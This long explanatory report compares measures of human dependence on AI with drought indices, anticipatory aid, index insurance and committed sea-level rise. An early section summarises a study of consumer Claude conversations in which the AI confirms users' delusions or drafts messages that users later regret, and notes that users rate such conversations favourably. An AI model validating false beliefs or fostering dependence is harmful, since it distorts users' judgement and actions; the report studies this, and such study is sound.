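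Some indicators of dependence on AI are much closer to the suspected harm than others. Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, just as the amount of light that plants absorb can fall for reasons other than drought. Spending by AI without human supervision is a more specific indicator, but a firm may let software reorder printer paper without losing control of anything. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence, and where the critical thresholds lie.

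### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest set of measurements so far concerns individuals and comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when they wrote the paper, and their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

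In the study's terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, if the AI confirms a user's delusion, the conversation is rated as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

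That was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The severe forms for value judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

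Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done, typically sending a message that Claude had drafted. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the chat to say so.

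Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics does not fully explain the increase. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. One year of volunteered ratings isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

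The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose test when the scale has only four levels. The study covers one company's product and cannot track individuals across conversations.

It does include a scale for dependence. At the lowest level, the user treats AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without it, and at the severe level, the user cannot function without it. This is close to what a dependence index should measure, but the rating relies on what people write to the AI, so a nurse who has lost the ability to triage patients unaided and hasn't noticed would be rated "none".

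### A staged indicator for one function

Unlike the European drought indicator, neither paper arranges its measures in causal order. A ministry could arrange measures this way for a single function, such as hospital triage. The thresholds here are invented.

| Stage | Condition | Series to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watch: use | Staff see the AI's recommendation before they judge the case themselves in over 80% of cases | Monthly share of cases, from software logs |
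| Warning: loss of unaided performance | Nurses make serious mistakes in over 10% of cases without the software | Error rate in regular drills |
| Alert: loss of the ability to take the function back | The hospital needs more than 30 days to bring unaided triage back under the 10% limit | Days needed in a yearly retraining exercise, and number of staff able to teach triage |

The nurses in the earlier example made serious mistakes with 8% of test cases in 2029 and 14% in 2032. If their hospitals used the software in nearly every case, they would have moved from watch to warning. Whether they were also at alert would depend on the results of the exercise. If two weeks of practice brought the error rate down to 9%, the skill would have weakened but still been recoverable. If nobody was left who could teach it, a much longer outage would be dangerous.

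A warning should require heavy AI use as well as poor drill scores, just as a drought alert requires more than unhealthy plants. Otherwise a hospital that was short of experienced nurses would appear dependent on AI. This rule reduces false warnings, but meeting both conditions does not prove that AI caused the decline. The ministry would also need an equivalent of the crop mask. If newly qualified nurses start every September, drill scores will dip every October, so the ministry should compare October scores only with those from other Octobers.

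A hospital that stops using the software should go into a recovery class until its drill scores improve. In the Norwegian trial, experienced endoscopists showed no clear loss of skill after AI was withdrawn, which suggests that recovery could be quick for some skills.

These changes can happen in a different order, however. If people invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, nursing schools might cut their triage courses before most hospitals had bought any software. The number of teachers would then fall first, while use was still low and working nurses still did well in drills. The ministry should therefore publish all three series as well as the combined stage, so that a fall in the number of teachers is visible even when the other two series look normal.

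The share of hospitals at each stage would be a better national figure than an average score, because in an average, well-practised hospitals would offset those that could not cope. Averaging across a hospital's functions would have the same problem, because good unaided triage does not help a hospital that can no longer match blood without software.

### How the indicator could mislead

Heavy use of AI is not in itself harmful. Sharma and colleagues, for example, do not consider people disempowered if they lose the ability to navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their data, software development made up about 40% of conversations but had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential, so someone who measured only use would have looked for the problem in the wrong place. Their measure doesn't cover lost programming skill, though, which may well be greatest where use is heaviest. A hospital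 under a watch should respond only by starting drills.

The lack of a long record is harder to get around. The WMO recommends at least 30 years of data for the SPI, and no hospital has 30 years of drills. If a ministry instead ranked hospitals against one another and called the worst 2% "exceptional", 2% would be exceptional every year, even if nurses at every hospital were getting better or worse together.

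The fixed limits in the table avoid this problem, but someone still has to justify the 10% limit, ideally by checking whether hospitals above it injure more patients during real outages. Drought researchers have struggled with the same task for decades, even though they have far more events to study.

New software also complicates the first series, because it can change what counts as a "recommendation". In 2027 a recommendation may be a coloured label on a screen, while by 2032 the system may assign the patient to a bed. The drills are less affected because nurses work without the software, so the hospital can use the same test whatever product it buys.

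Finally, people can manipulate an indicator of their own behaviour, whereas a farmer cannot reduce rainfall to qualify for a more severe drought class. A hospital that loses money at the warning level can send its best nurses to the drill, rehearse the test cases, or have staff click a box to record a judgement they never made. Kulveit and colleagues' count of corporate decisions can be manipulated in the same way, since a manager can approve everything the AI proposes and call the decisions human.

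User satisfaction would be an especially poor target, because a company that maximised it could easily increase the dependence it was trying to reduce. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement, often with regret.

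Inspectors could make the hospital drills harder to manipulate by choosing the date and the nurses at random and keeping the cases secret. They would still have to reuse some cases to keep the test equally difficult from year to year, and some of those would leak.

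## Acting and paying on an index: early-action triggers and index insurance

An index of drought or of dependence on AI protects people only if someone acts on it. Aid agencies have usually raised money after a disaster became obvious. In *anticipatory action*, they agree beforehand on a plan, the money to pay for it, and a trigger, which is the forecast or index value at which they will act. In *index insurance*, the insurer pays compensation when an index passes an agreed value, without inspecting anyone's losses. Both approaches save time, but they go wrong when the index doesn't match the actual harm.

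### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose that early help costs C and would avoid a loss of L if a drought came. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs pL on average, where p is the probability of drought. It is therefore worth acting when

p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, if fodder and cash for a district cost $2 million and would avoid $10 million in losses, an agency should act whenever the probability of those losses is above 20%.

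Under this rule, the agency will act on many false alarms. Suppose it receives 100 warnings over the years, each giving a 30% chance of drought, and acts on all of them. It spends $200 million, including $140 million on 70 false alarms, and avoids $300 million in losses in the 30 droughts that occur, for a net gain of $100 million.

UNDRR's *From data to decisions* reports that at a UN meeting in March 2026, a speaker from the Philippines cited evidence from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that each dollar spent on anticipatory action avoided up to $4.39 in losses. If that figure applies to cases where the hazard strikes, it implies a threshold of 1/4.39, or 23%. But $4.39 is the best case, and if a dollar avoids only two dollars of losses, the threshold is 50%.

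False alarms are seldom a complete waste, because poor households can use cash in a normal year too. If early help is worth v even without a drought, the rule becomes

p > (C − v)/(L − v)

With v at $1 million, the threshold in the example falls from 20% to 11%.

The simple rule also compares acting now with never acting, whereas a slow hazard often leaves time to wait for better information. Whether to act early depends on how quickly help loses its value. With a 30% chance of drought, acting now gains $1 million on average (0.3 × 10 − 2). Suppose the agency could wait three months and know for certain whether drought was coming, but late help would cost $3 million and avoid only $5 million in losses. Waiting would then gain $0.6 million on average (0.3 × 2), so the agency should act now. If late help still avoided $8 million, waiting would gain $1.5 million on average, so the agency should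 wait.

All these calculations depend on accurate probabilities. If droughts followed only 10% of the "30%" warnings, the agency would spend $200 million to avoid $100 million in losses. Forecasters can check drought probabilities by comparing past forecasts with what happened, but no comparable record exists for forecasts of harm from dependence on AI.

### Somalia in 2011

On 20 July 2011 the UN declared a famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and later in four more areas. Forecasters had been warning of a crisis for 11 months. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that two early-warning organisations issued 78 bulletins and gave agencies and donors more than 50 briefings. One of them was the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), whose *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes a specific famine warning issued that March.

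Donors barely increased funding until the declaration. They had given $309 million to that year's appeal by 20 July, and the total reached $625 million a month later. The famine killed an estimated 258,000 people.

Bailey interviewed 30 donors, agency staff and forecasters to find out why. Officials feared the blame for spending money on a crisis that never came more than the blame for acting late. The cost-loss rule can be rewritten for such an official. If k is the blame for a false alarm and b is the blame for delay, the official acts only when

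p > k/(k + b)

If k is four times b, the official waits for a probability of 80%, even when the public interest would justify acting at 20%. A more accurate forecast helps only if it raises the probability above 80% while there is still time to act. This fits FEWS NET's conclusion that preventable emergencies are likely to persist without incentives for early action, however good the warnings are.

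Fear of false alarms was part of the problem, but Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, mainly blame the war. Western governments were trying to keep aid away from al Shabaab, the Islamist group that controlled the worst-affected areas, and funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Aid workers feared prosecution under American counter-terrorism law. The World Food Programme left in January 2010 after repeated attacks on its staff and a UN inquiry into diverted food, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning.

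Seal and Bailey list five things agencies need to respond in time: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, money, the capacity to deliver, and legal protection. They suggest that releasing funds on agreed triggers might bypass some of the politics. This would have supplied the money, but it could not have lifted al Shabaab's ban or changed American law.

### A trigger agreed in advance

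The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, later set up such a system in Somalia. It first triggered in June 2020, when forecasters projected severe food insecurity because of COVID-19, locusts and floods. The framework had no trigger specific to drought, which caused ambiguity when other threats set it off, according to PreventionWeb's *UN OCHA anticipatory action*. Actions planned for a drought, such as repairing wells, do little to help a family whose crops are flooded.

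In February 2021, a high probability of drought and forecasts of greater food insecurity met the thresholds again. PreventionWeb reports that the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) allocated $20 million in April. According to CERF, seven UN agencies and 45 partners used the money to provide food, water, health care and other help to 661,166 people, at about $30 per person.

The response was much faster than in 2011, although two months passed between the trigger and the allocation. It could not prevent a catastrophe at that scale. The drought became one of the worst in the region's history, and an estimated 43,000 excess deaths occurred in Somalia in 2022, the year after the payment.

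OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) calls the framework a "living document" that agencies can adapt in real time. That helps when a trigger turns out to be badly designed. It also weakens the commitment, because people who can rewrite a trigger during a crisis can reintroduce the delay it was meant to remove.

### What the evaluations found

Much of the early evidence came from asking recipients what they thought. In Ethiopia, CERF released another $20 million in December 2020, early in a drought that lasted five rainy seasons. More than 60% of recipients surveyed said their quality of life had improved, according to ALNAP, a humanitarian learning network. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened to them without the aid.

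Later studies included comparison groups. In 2024, FAO gave cash to 2,400 Somali households before the peak of a drought, then compared 1,600 of them with 1,600 that had received none. FAO's *Evidence in action* (2025) reports better food security, more savings and less displacement among the recipients. FAO ran the programme it was judging, so independent confirmation would be useful. Niazi, Poudel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,635 households in the Somali district of Baidoa three times, comparing changes over time between those that received early cash and those that did not. The researchers say rigorous evidence on slow droughts is still scarce.

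A comparison with households that received nothing shows that cash helps. Showing that early cash is better requires a comparison with households that received the same amount later. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reviews studies of both kinds, including experiments in Bangladesh, Nepal, Mongolia and Nigeria. It finds strong evidence that acting early can reduce short-term hardship, and that in many cases it helps households protect themselves before conditions are at their worst.

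Earlier payments may not always be better. Pople, Premand and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Earlier the Better?* that poor rural households may sensibly consume more in some seasons than in others, because prices and the demand for their labour change through the year. In Niger, they randomised when households received drought payments to test whether earlier was better. Researchers are running another randomised trial in Chad, where drought triggers were reached in April and May 2026. According to *Cash, Crops and Climate* in the AEA RCT Registry, the trial will test whether giving seeds as well as cash brings any further benefit, and whether an early lump sum before planting works better than other timing.

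The case for pre-agreed money is therefore good where people would otherwise get no help or get it very late, but the gain from making a reliable payment a few months earlier is less certain.

### Why a cautious farmer might refuse insurance

Index insurance, also called *parametric insurance*, is cheap because nobody has to visit the farm, and it gives a farmer no reason to neglect the crop in the hope of a larger payment. The drawback is *basis risk*, the mismatch between the loss and the payout. For a loss S and a payout Y, it can be written as

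basis risk = S − Y

*Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance* (Gao, Yang and Liu, 2024) divides the sources of basis risk into a poorly chosen index, a contract that covers the wrong weeks of the growing season, and a weather station too far from the farm.

Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, showed how much this changes the decision to buy. In an invented example, a farmer has $1,000 and loses $600 in one year out of five. A policy also pays $600 in one year out of five, but not always in the years when the farmer has a loss. The fair premium would be $120, but the insurer adds 50% for its costs and charges $180. The table shows what the farmer has left with and without the policy.

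| | Index pays $600 | Index pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer loses $600** | 14% of years: $820 instead of $400 | 6% of years: $220 instead of $400 |
| **Farmer loses nothing** | 6% of years: $1,420 instead of $1,000 | 74% of years: $820 instead of $1,000 |

Without the policy, the farmer is left with $400 at worst. With it, the worst case is $220, because the farmer has lost the crop and also paid the premium. Someone who cared only about the worst case would therefore not buy it. Someone who didn't mind risk would also refuse, because the policy costs $60 a year more than it pays on average. Only people between these extremes might want it, and Clarke found that for standard models of preferences, demand rises and then falls as buyers become more cautious.

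Even these buyers want little index insurance. In this example, a farmer who cares equally about each percentage change in wealth would insure about 6% of the loss, compared with about 35% under an ordinary policy that has the same price and always pays when the crop fails.

Every risk-averse buyer should refuse the policy if the premium is high enough. In this example, the index pays in 70% of the years in which the farmer has a loss, so the average payment in a loss year is 70% of the cover. Once the premium reaches 70% of the cover, or 3.5 times the fair price, the farmer gains nothing on average even in loss years.

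Clarke used this to explain why so few poor farmers bought rainfall cover. In trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought it, although they overwhelmingly named rainfall as their main risk. The most cautious seemed especially reluctant. Other economists had blamed poor understanding, distrust or lack of cash. Using nine years of maize yields and calculated payouts from 31 subdistricts in an unnamed developing country, Clarke found that no risk-averse farmer should pay more than 1.75 times the fair price. Every unsubsidised Indian policy for which he had a figure cost at least that much. The comparison combines two sets of data, so it shows that refusing cover could be rational, but it doesn't show that Indian farmers refused for this reason.

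How much cover a cautious farmer wants can depend on the contract's design. Clarke calculated that even the most cautious farmer would want full cover if a local savings group refunded the premium whenever a member lost a crop and received no payout. Lichtenberg and Iglesias let farmers choose the trigger as well as the amount, and found that cautious farmers preferred cover for catastrophes, even though this choice can increase basis risk.

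### Malawi and the wrong maize

Governments can buy index insurance too. African Risk Capacity (ARC), an agency of the African Union with its own insurance company, sells them drought cover. Its model uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a chosen crop had enough water, then estimates how many people a shortfall would affect and what helping them would cost.

Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the campaign group ActionAid, says the policy would pay up to $30 million if drought affected more than 1.39 million people and the response cost more than $58.58 million. A severe drought followed. In May 2016 the government, working with UN agencies and charities, found that 6.5 million people needed food. But the model used for the policy estimated that 20,594 people were affected, so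 the policy paid nothing.

ARC checked the rainfall data against rain gauges in Malawi, found them accurate, and concluded that the model had performed as designed. According to its announcement of the payout (African Risk Capacity, 2016), surveys of farmers then showed that many had switched to maize that matures in 90 days, while the model assumed a variety that takes 120–140 days. The slower maize could recover when rain came late, but the faster maize had no time to, and the dry spells came when it most needed water.

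Officials told The Nation, a Malawian newspaper, that changing only the crop raised the estimate from about 20,000 people to two million. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payment of $8.1 million in November 2016. The money arrived in January 2017, although Malawi had planned for a payment in May so that food distribution could begin by August. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

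ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance, and ARC rejected its findings, as VOA reported. ARC and the government agree with the campaigners about the main facts but disagree about how to interpret them. ARC blames an outdated assumption in a sound model and considers the corrected estimate reasonable. Reeves replies that the model also omits rising food prices and the effects of earlier disasters. The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the number of people the government had found in need, which supports Reeves's view that the crop wasn't the only problem.

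The policy had no agreed procedure for reviewing a decision. An official told Reeves that ARC's staff had refused a review and that the government had to appeal to ARC's board. ARC denied that any negotiation took place. The German government, one of ARC's main funders, did not want the case to become a precedent. Refusing to pay would have left hungry people without help because of a mistake about seeds. But if a buyer can renegotiate after the season, the payout no longer depends on a rule fixed in advance, and neither side can predict it. A contract could avoid this choice by including a small reserve for droughts that the index misses and an appeals procedure with a deadline.

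ARC has had some successes. In its first season, it paid $26 million to Mauritania, Niger and Senegal. Malawi did not renew its policy for 2016–17, but it was later insured again and received $11.2 million after a drought in 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group issue $11.2 million*.

### Herders in northern Kenya

Kenya's Livestock Insurance Program pays herders when satellite images show unusually poor pasture, so a herder who loses goats to disease while the pasture is green receives nothing. Gao and colleagues report that the scheme, which the government and the World Bank support, covers more than 18,000 herders. Enrolment in a publicly backed scheme does not show how many herders would pay the full price, or whether the money reaches those whose animals die.

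Jensen, Mude and Barrett (2018), in *How Basis Risk and Spatiotemporal Adverse Selection Influence Demand for Index Insurance*, studied how basis risk and *spatiotemporal adverse selection* affect demand in this region. Spatiotemporal adverse selection means that people buy mainly in the places and seasons where they expect a payout. Suppose an insurer charges $20 for $100 of cover because the policy pays out in one season out of five. If herders buy mostly when the rains already look poor, and the chance of a payout is then 40%, the insurer pays out on average twice what it collects. Closing sales before anyone can judge the season reduces this problem, as does charging a different price in each area.

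### Why nobody can insure a rising sea

Insurance turns a large, uncertain loss into a small, certain cost. This works because most policyholders in any year have no loss and pay for the few who do. If a house worth $200,000 will certainly be under water in 40 years, there is no risk to share, and the owner's premiums must cover the whole loss. An insurer that adds 25% for its expenses would have to collect $6,250 a year, ignoring interest. The owner could instead save $5,000 a year and have $200,000 at the end.

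As the sea rises, whether a flood will happen in any given year remains uncertain, so an insurer can cover floods for a time. In the earlier coastal town example, a 20 cm rise brought the expected loss to $3.7 million a year. Another 20 cm would raise it to about $27 million a year, more than half the damage from a single flood. A policy renewed each year protects the town against that year's flood but not against rising premiums.

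Insurance becomes unaffordable for many households long before losses become certain. Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen (2025), in *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, note that insurers have withdrawn from parts of California. Where ordinary cover is still sold, a household may be able to afford it only by agreeing to pay the first tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars of damage itself. Their model shows that insurance paying a small fixed sum after each disaster can then be worth more to the household than an ordinary policy. The model assumes that every damaging event triggers the payment, so it leaves out the possibility that worries Clarke's cautious farmer, a loss with no payout.

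The speed of sea-level rise is also uncertain, and an insurer could in principle cover the risk of it being faster than expected. But a faster rise would affect most of the world's coasts at once, so the insurer would face nearly all its claims together.

### A trigger for lost skill

None of the works on AI discussed so far proposes paying out on an index of dependence, but the hospital example shows what such a system would involve. Nurses' unaided skill is almost certain to decline if they never practise, so this loss resembles the rising sea, and its cost belongs in the training budget. An outage is more like a flood because nobody knows when it will come.

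A hospital can use the cost-loss rule to decide how much practice to pay for. Suppose refresher training costs $50,000 a year, and well-practised nurses would avoid $400,000 of harm in a long outage. Training is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an outage exceeds 12.5%. If the chance is 20%, training avoids an average of $80,000 of harm a year, although it may look unnecessary in the four years out of five without an outage.

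A ministry could release the money automatically when nurses make serious mistakes with more than 10% of the cases in an unannounced drill. Some hospitals would get the money by chance. If the true rate is 8% at each of 200 hospitals and each drill uses 500 cases, about nine hospitals will exceed 10%. With 100 cases per drill, about 35 will. These false alarms would do little harm here, since the nurses would still get useful practice, but they would use up money that other hospitals needed more.

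An independent trustee should hold the fund, with a legal duty to pay when inspectors report a result above 10%. If the hospital held it, it could spend the money on something more urgent, and a minister who had to approve each payment would face the same incentives that delayed aid to Somalia.

The model in Malawi correctly measured rainfall for a crop that many farmers no longer grew. A drill could become outdated in the same way, which suggests checking each year that it still resembles the work. If the drill tests nurses on patients at the front desk, but by 2032 most patients describe their symptoms by phone, nurses could pass it and still fail in an outage.

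To put people back in charge, a hospital needs more than money. It needs instructors who can still teach unaided triage, enough staff to work without the software, and a contract that lets it switch the software off. If the last instructors have retired, a payment will not bring their knowledge back. The first payment should therefore come while the hospital can still use it, and part of the money should keep instructors employed.

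### When every hospital loses at once

Insurance for the outages themselves is easier to design. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2025) simulates a policy that covers failures of the cloud servers on which much software runs. A hospital could buy a similar policy that makes a fixed payment whenever its AI system is down for more than a few hours. The payment would not depend on how many patients were harmed, so the hospital would keep the full benefit of having well-practised nurses. An ordinary policy that reimbursed the harm would weaken the hospital's incentive to keep its nurses in practice.

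The right size for a fixed payment depends on how the buyer weighs overpayment against underpayment. Suppose half of all outages cost the hospital $100,000 and the other half $500,000. In Maier and Scherer's method, which squares the gap between loss and payout, the best payment is $300,000 if the buyer minds both errors equally. If the buyer gives underpayment twice the weight before squaring, the best payment is $420,000. A larger payment also means a higher premium. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) extends the method to account for the premium and the buyer's attitude to risk.

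The harder problem is that many hospitals may use the same AI system. Suppose 200 hospitals each face a 5% chance a year of an outage that costs $1 million. If the outages are independent, about ten hospitals have one in a typical year, and an insurer with $20 million can almost always pay. If all 200 depend on one supplier and fail together, the insurer owes nothing in 95% of years and $200 million in the rest. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs ten times as much in reserve.

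A formula shows how quickly pooling stops working. If n policyholders each have losses with a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of their average loss is

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If the loss on one policy has a standard deviation of s, the standard deviation of the average loss across 100 policyholders is a tenth of s when their losses are independent. The figure rises to 46% of s if each pair of losses has a correlation of 0.2, and adding more policyholders cannot bring it below about 45%. Gao and colleagues found in a simulation that basis risk largely averaged out across 100 weather contracts, but they assumed the contracts were independent. This averaging also helps the insurer rather than the farmer who loses a crop and receives no payout.

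Hospitals could reduce the correlation by using different suppliers, provided those suppliers did not all rely on the same underlying model or data centre. International reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, could spread the remaining risk to countries that use other systems. A government could also promise to pay for the largest outages and borrow the money when one occurred.

These remedies would be much weaker against the losses that Kulveit and colleagues fear. If AI reduced the demand for human work in almost every occupation, unemployment funds would face claims from workers across the economy as contributions fell, and a state that relied on income tax would lose revenue too. The choice of index would also matter, because a fund that paid out when employment in exposed occupations fell behind employment in the rest would pay nothing if both fell at the same rate.

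Such a change would still make the owners of the AI systems richer. A public fund that held shares in AI companies could grow in value while wages fell, which an ordinary insurance pool cannot do. The fund would have to buy the shares before their price reflected the change, and people would need enough political influence to make sure it paid them.

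## Committed change and irreversibility

Climate scientists call a change *committed* when past actions have made it unavoidable, even if those actions stop now. Some sea level rise is committed, and nobody can insure a house against a rise that is certain to come. Something similar could happen to a profession that hires too few beginners, because the shortage of experienced people appears only years later, although people can do more about a staff shortage than about a warm ocean.

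### What counts as committed

The IPCC's *Glossary* defines climate change commitment as the unavoidable future change that results from inertia in physical and socio-economic systems. Estimates differ in what they hold fixed:

- The *zero emissions commitment* is the further warming after all emissions stop.
- The *constant composition commitment* is the further change if the mix of gases in the air stays as it is.
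- The *constant emissions commitment* is the further change if people go on emitting at the same rate.

If emissions stay constant, much of the later warming comes from gases not yet emitted. That warming is unavoidable only if governments and firms cannot change course. A coal plant may well run for another 30 years, but its owner could close it tomorrow. It is clearer to call this policy inertia, and to keep "committed" for change that would continue even if its cause stopped.

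Forecasting the sea level in 2100 requires guessing how much people will emit until then. An estimate of committed change instead assumes that emissions stop, so it will usually be lower than the forecast.

Nor does commitment require a tipping point, which the IPCC defines as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Any system that responds slowly has some committed change. Suppose a certain amount of warming would eventually raise the sea by 2 m, and that each year the sea closes about 1/500 of the remaining gap. After t years at that temperature, the rise in metres is

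2 × (1 − exp(−t/500))

which is 0.36 m after a century. The other 1.64 m is committed for as long as the temperature stays where it is. This system has no threshold, and if the temperature returned to its starting level, the sea would slowly fall back.

### Why the sea keeps rising

The temperature will not fall quickly by itself, because 15–40% of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. Heat spreads slowly into the deep ocean, where the water expands as it warms, and ice sheets take centuries or millennia to adjust to a warmer climate. For these reasons, the UNFCCC's *Technical guide on sea level rise* (2025) projects that the sea will keep rising for centuries or millennia even if people curb warming. Loss of land ice has caused over 40% of the rise so far, and expansion slightly under 40%. The rate of rise more than doubled, from 2.13 mm a year in 1993–2002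 to 4.77 mm a year in 2014–2023.

In the *Summary for Policymakers* of its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated sea-level rise over the next 2,000 years for three levels of warming.

| Warming limited to | Rise over 2,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C | about 2–3 m |
| 2°C | 2–6 m |
| 5°C | 19–22 m |

The IPCC has low confidence in all three ranges, including the narrow one at 5°C. The sea would also keep rising for millennia after the first 2,000 years. For this reason, the IPCC considers the 2–3 m in the table consistent with conditions about 125,000 years ago, when the planet was 0.5–1.5°C warmer than in 1850–1900 and the sea was probably 5–10 m higher than today.

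Newer work suggests that part of Antarctica may already be past a threshold. Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming*, modelled the ice sheet's 18 drainage basins separately. Some lose ice gradually as the climate warms, while others have a threshold beyond which large parts eventually disintegrate. Warming of perhaps only 1–2°C triggers the long-term collapse of about 40% of West Antarctica's marine ice, which rests on bedrock below sea level. In East Antarctica, marine ice that could raise sea level by about 5 m is at risk at 2–5°C of warming.

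A marine ice sheet can collapse because of a feedback. Warm seawater melts the ice from below, and the line where it begins to float retreats inland. If the bedrock slopes down inland, the ice at the new line is thicker, so it flows into the sea faster and the line retreats again.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that the 40% may already be committed at today's warming. ICCI's *Different Regions of Antarctica Have Distinct Tipping Points for Irreversible Ice Loss* (2026) puts the resulting sea-level rise at roughly 2 m. The commitment is uncertain because current warming lies within the estimated range for the threshold.

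The size of a commitment also does not determine how soon the harm will come. *West Antarctic Meltwater can Prevent an AMOC Collapse* (2025) cites estimates of 500 to 13,000 years for the whole West Antarctic ice sheet to collapse, and 1,000 to 15,000 years for Greenland's. A sea-level rise of 2 m spread over 500 years would add 4 mm a year, nearly doubling the current rate. The same rise over 13,000 years would add 0.15 mm a year, which hardly anyone would notice.

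### Irreversible for how long?

The IPCC calls a change irreversible *on a given timescale* if natural recovery would take substantially longer than that. If a glacier needs 1,000 years to grow back, its loss is irreversible over the lifetime of a dam downstream, but not over the much longer timescales that geologists study. The definition leaves out anything people might do to repair the damage.

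Some systems also show *hysteresis*, which means that reversing the cause does not take the system back along the path it came by. A standard equation illustrates this. Let x be the state of an ice sheet, positive when it is large and negative when it is small, and let f be the pressure from warming:

dx/dt = x − x³ − f

When f is zero, the ice sheet can rest at x = 1 (large) or x = −1 (small). Suppose it starts large. As f rises, the ice sheet shrinks a little, until at f = 0.385 the large state disappears and x falls to about −1.15. Bringing f back to zero now leaves the ice sheet small, at x = −1. It regrows only if f drops below −0.385, a colder climate than the one it started in. Between these two values of f, the ice sheet can be in either state, depending only on its history. Simulations of the Antarctic ice sheet show this kind of behaviour, though real ice is far more complicated.

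The system is not committed to collapse as soon as f passes the threshold. Just above f = 0.385, the collapse starts very slowly, and the large ice sheet recovers if f returns to zero while x is still positive. The time available to bring f back down depends on how far f is above the threshold. In this equation, while that excess is small, quadrupling it roughly halves the time.

Whether a particular system has such a threshold is an empirical question. Armstrong McKay (2022) notes that researchers have argued against counting Arctic summer sea ice as a tipping point, though it looks like an obvious candidate. Rapid loss alone is therefore poor evidence of a tipping point.

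### How to report a commitment

The IPCC gives a separate likely range for global sea-level rise, relative to 1995–2014, for each emissions scenario and date, and it has medium confidence in these ranges.

| Emissions | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.28–0.55 m | 0.37–0.86 m |
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.46–0.99 m |
| Intermediate | 0.44–0.76 m | 0.66–1.33 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |

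Every scenario includes some future emissions, so these are not pure commitments. Published projections for 2050 agree closely and depend little on the emissions scenario, while those for 2100 differ widely.

A "likely" range has a probability of at least 66%, so there may be a one-in-three chance that sea level ends up outside it. The range also includes only processes that scientists understand with at least medium confidence. It leaves out, for example, the collapse of ice cliffs that rise about 100 m above the water, which may break under their own weight. The IPCC reports this possibility separately, using one ice-sheet model and structured expert judgement. With very high emissions, it cannot rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150.

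Merging these outcomes into a single range would require a probability that nobody can defend. The IPCC uses the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where experts do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The drawback of reporting the outcomes separately is that a harbour authority may read only the table and build its wall for 1 m of sea-level rise.

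### A shortage of senior staff

None of the works on AI discussed so far estimates a commitment in this way, but a simple model of a profession shows how one could arise. Suppose 100 people enter each year, take ten years to become senior and then work for another thirty, so the profession has 1,000 juniors and 3,000 seniors. In year 0, employers give much of the beginners' work to AI and start hiring only 50 people a year. In year 5, they reverse the cut and hire 100 a year again.

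| Year | Juniors | Seniors | Shortage of seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3,000 | none |
| 5 | 750 | 3,000 | none |
| 10 | 750 | 3,000 | none |
| 15 | 1,000 | 2,750 | 8.3% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,750 | 8.3% |
| 45 | 1,000 | 3,000 | none |

The shortage begins after year 10, when the first small cohort should be filling senior posts. It reaches 8.3% in year 15 and stays there until year 40, when the small cohorts begin to retire. If employers cut entry by a fraction h for d years, and people work as seniors for L years, the largest shortage is

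h × d/L

provided d is no longer than L. Here that is 0.5 × 5/30. The length of training affects when the shortage arrives but not how large it gets.

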